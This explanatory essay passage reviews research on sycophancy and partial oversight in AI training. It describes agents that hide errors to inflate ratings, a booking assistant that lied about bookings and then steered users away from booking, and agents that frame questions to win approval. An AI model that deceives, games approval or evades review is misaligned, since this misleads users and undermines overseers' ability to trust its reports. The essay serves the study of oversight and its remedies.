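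There may also be several kinds of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations. A classifier that read only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated the three perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. A fix for one kind might therefore leave the others in place, and this would be hard to detect from the text alone. It is also unclear whether measurements of sycophancy match what users would call flattery. A review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and no research on how people perceive it.

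### When the adviser sees only part of the work

The user in the booking experiment gave a thumbs-up to a lie because they couldn't see the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their analysis, the adviser compares attempts by judging what probably happened from the part of the record they can see.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and the adviser sees only a log. The agent can install it normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −4, and skipping 0. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix.

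If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either skipped it or hid a failure. An adviser who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the adviser sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this adviser's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. The same would happen with any adviser who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below two thirds. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent gets a higher score by making its work look better than it is.

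A suspicious adviser causes the opposite problem. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. The adviser suspects that the agent skipped the step and gives the agent a lower rating. So the agent learns to print a long log that the adviser would rather not read. This is overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to keep the adviser from underrating it.

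Lang and colleagues prove that a policy must show at least one of these two failures if training on partial views selects it and rules out the policies that are truly best. The proof assumes that each course of events always produces the same visible record, that the adviser's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that comparisons are unlimited, so collecting more wouldn't help. The result extends to DPO.

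One response is to interpret feedback according to what the adviser believed. In an old experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes praised it when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that this praise is still informative. If the system accounts for the person's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can learn that the person values grasping rather than hovering.

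Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated adviser whose beliefs they knew exactly. It fixed three of four cases in which ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so it was impossible to infer from the adviser's choices how much the adviser would mind the messages being off.

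Real advisers' beliefs are much harder to know. Lang and Forré suggest describing those beliefs with a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and using a large AI model to represent the features. They offer proofs and small worked examples, but haven't tested the idea on people.

### When the adviser trusts the model

Advisers who can see everything may still accept what the model tells them. An influential 2022 experiment found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong, and people who sent no messages did best. This suggests that people answered the questions they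 knew and trusted the model on the rest.

Answering the questions one knows and deferring to the model on the rest can look like good oversight. In a hypothetical case, a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%, without ever catching a mistake in the model's reasoning. As models take on harder problems, the person can answer a smaller share of the questions, so the benefit shrinks. This strategy doesn't explain the 2022 results on a reading task, where people had no time to read the whole story.

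In a new experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though more so when it was right. Those without extra guidance ended up with 74% correct, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. When they found no evidence against an answer, many took that as confirmation.

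None of this required the model to try to persuade anyone, but AI systems that do try can be very good at it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Winning a donation is different from getting an expert to accept a faulty proof, but the finding makes it unsafe to assume that experienced advisers are immune to persuasion.

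### Choosing the question

In most preference training, people judge answers to questions the model didn't choose. When a system asks for help because it is stuck, it chooses the question, the wording and the evidence, which gives it more ways to gain approval. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant got stuck when its tool failed. It could have honestly reported the error and asked whether to try another way. Instead, it learned to ask questions such as whether the user was sure about going to New York in that weather.

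An agent can also influence advice in less obvious ways, through how it words a question and what it shows the adviser. A client who hasn't thought about the limit may say yes to "Quick means under 22 seconds, right?" but has to supply the figure when asked "What is the limit in seconds?" If an agent shows an adviser only its finished list of institutions, the adviser can't see that two authors share one. Including the authors' names would make the duplicate easy to explain.

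An agent can also choose what the adviser judges. Suppose it has made one mistake in a report's wording, which the adviser would catch 80% of the time, and another in the statistics, which the adviser would catch 20% of the time. The agent would get approval 20% of the time if it asked for a check of the wording, and 80% of the time if it asked about the statistics. A reward for approval would teach it to ask about whatever the adviser understands least.

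The reward can be designed differently. On HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues rewarded only questions that targeted a recorded gap, so a leading question gained the agent nothing. Good questions can also make people's advice more useful. In the Minecraft experiment, players' help worked more often and took much less of their time when a trained model questioned them. The game determined whether the advice had worked.

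Recchia and colleagues had less success. Half of their participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. Experts reviewed the questions from cases where GPT-4's answer was wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The Minecraft players already knew how to find stone, whereas the people researching surgery had to learn the subject in 20 minutes. Targeted questions therefore seem to help most when the adviser already has the missing knowledge, as in an information stall.

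When the adviser doesn't know the answer, hearing both sides may help. Recchia and colleagues cite studies in which judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single speaker who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But they know of no published test with human judges in which such a method beat showing people a leading model's answer. An agent would be sensible to ask for the adviser's view before revealing its own, and to include the evidence against the option it prefers. Both steps take little effort, though neither has been tested directly with agents that are stuck.

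### Remedies

The strongest remedy is to reward outcomes instead of approval. A model can't flatter a program that checks whether the airline has a reservation. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests how much a better judge could help. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception, then had a judge pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, and about 25% of the time when it was an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Such a judge exists only for questions with known answers, and a model can still cheat when a check is incomplete.

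Using another AI model as the judge is less dependable. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the judge often missed. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which would have made the problem harder to notice.

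Developers can also wait for the consequences before asking for feedback. A traveller who rates the assistant after the departure date knows whether the ticket existed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's behaviour after an update on too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings are scarcer and harder to trace to a particular answer. People may also remain happy with advice that harmed them, and a model trained to maximise satisfaction over months could gain from influencing what users want. Williams and colleagues trained models over up to ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harm, but they suspect that their training method was too weak. It would be safer to use later feedback to correct judgements of specific answers than to reward a model for keeping someone satisfied.

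Showing advisers the full record removes the cause of both failures in Lang and colleagues' theory, provided that people can read and understand it. For an agent that writes thousands of lines of logs, they can't read it every time. They could check a random sample, but the sample may have to be large. In the CUDA example, suppose the adviser sees the full record in a fraction q of cases and then gives a hidden failure its true value of −6. Hiding stops paying when

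(1 − q) × (−0.6) + q × (−6) < −4,

which requires q to be above 63%. If the adviser instead gives every hidden failure they find a score of −40, checking about 9% of cases is enough. Spot checks can therefore be affordable, but only if the penalty for concealment is much larger than the harm from a single failure, and only if the checkers recognise concealment when they see it.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove that when a person and an assistant each know things the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make it optimal for the assistant to defer to them less. An assistant may therefore ask better-informed advisers for help less often. Advisers could still catch mistakes the assistant never asked about if they had a record that it couldn't edit and that they could open at any time.
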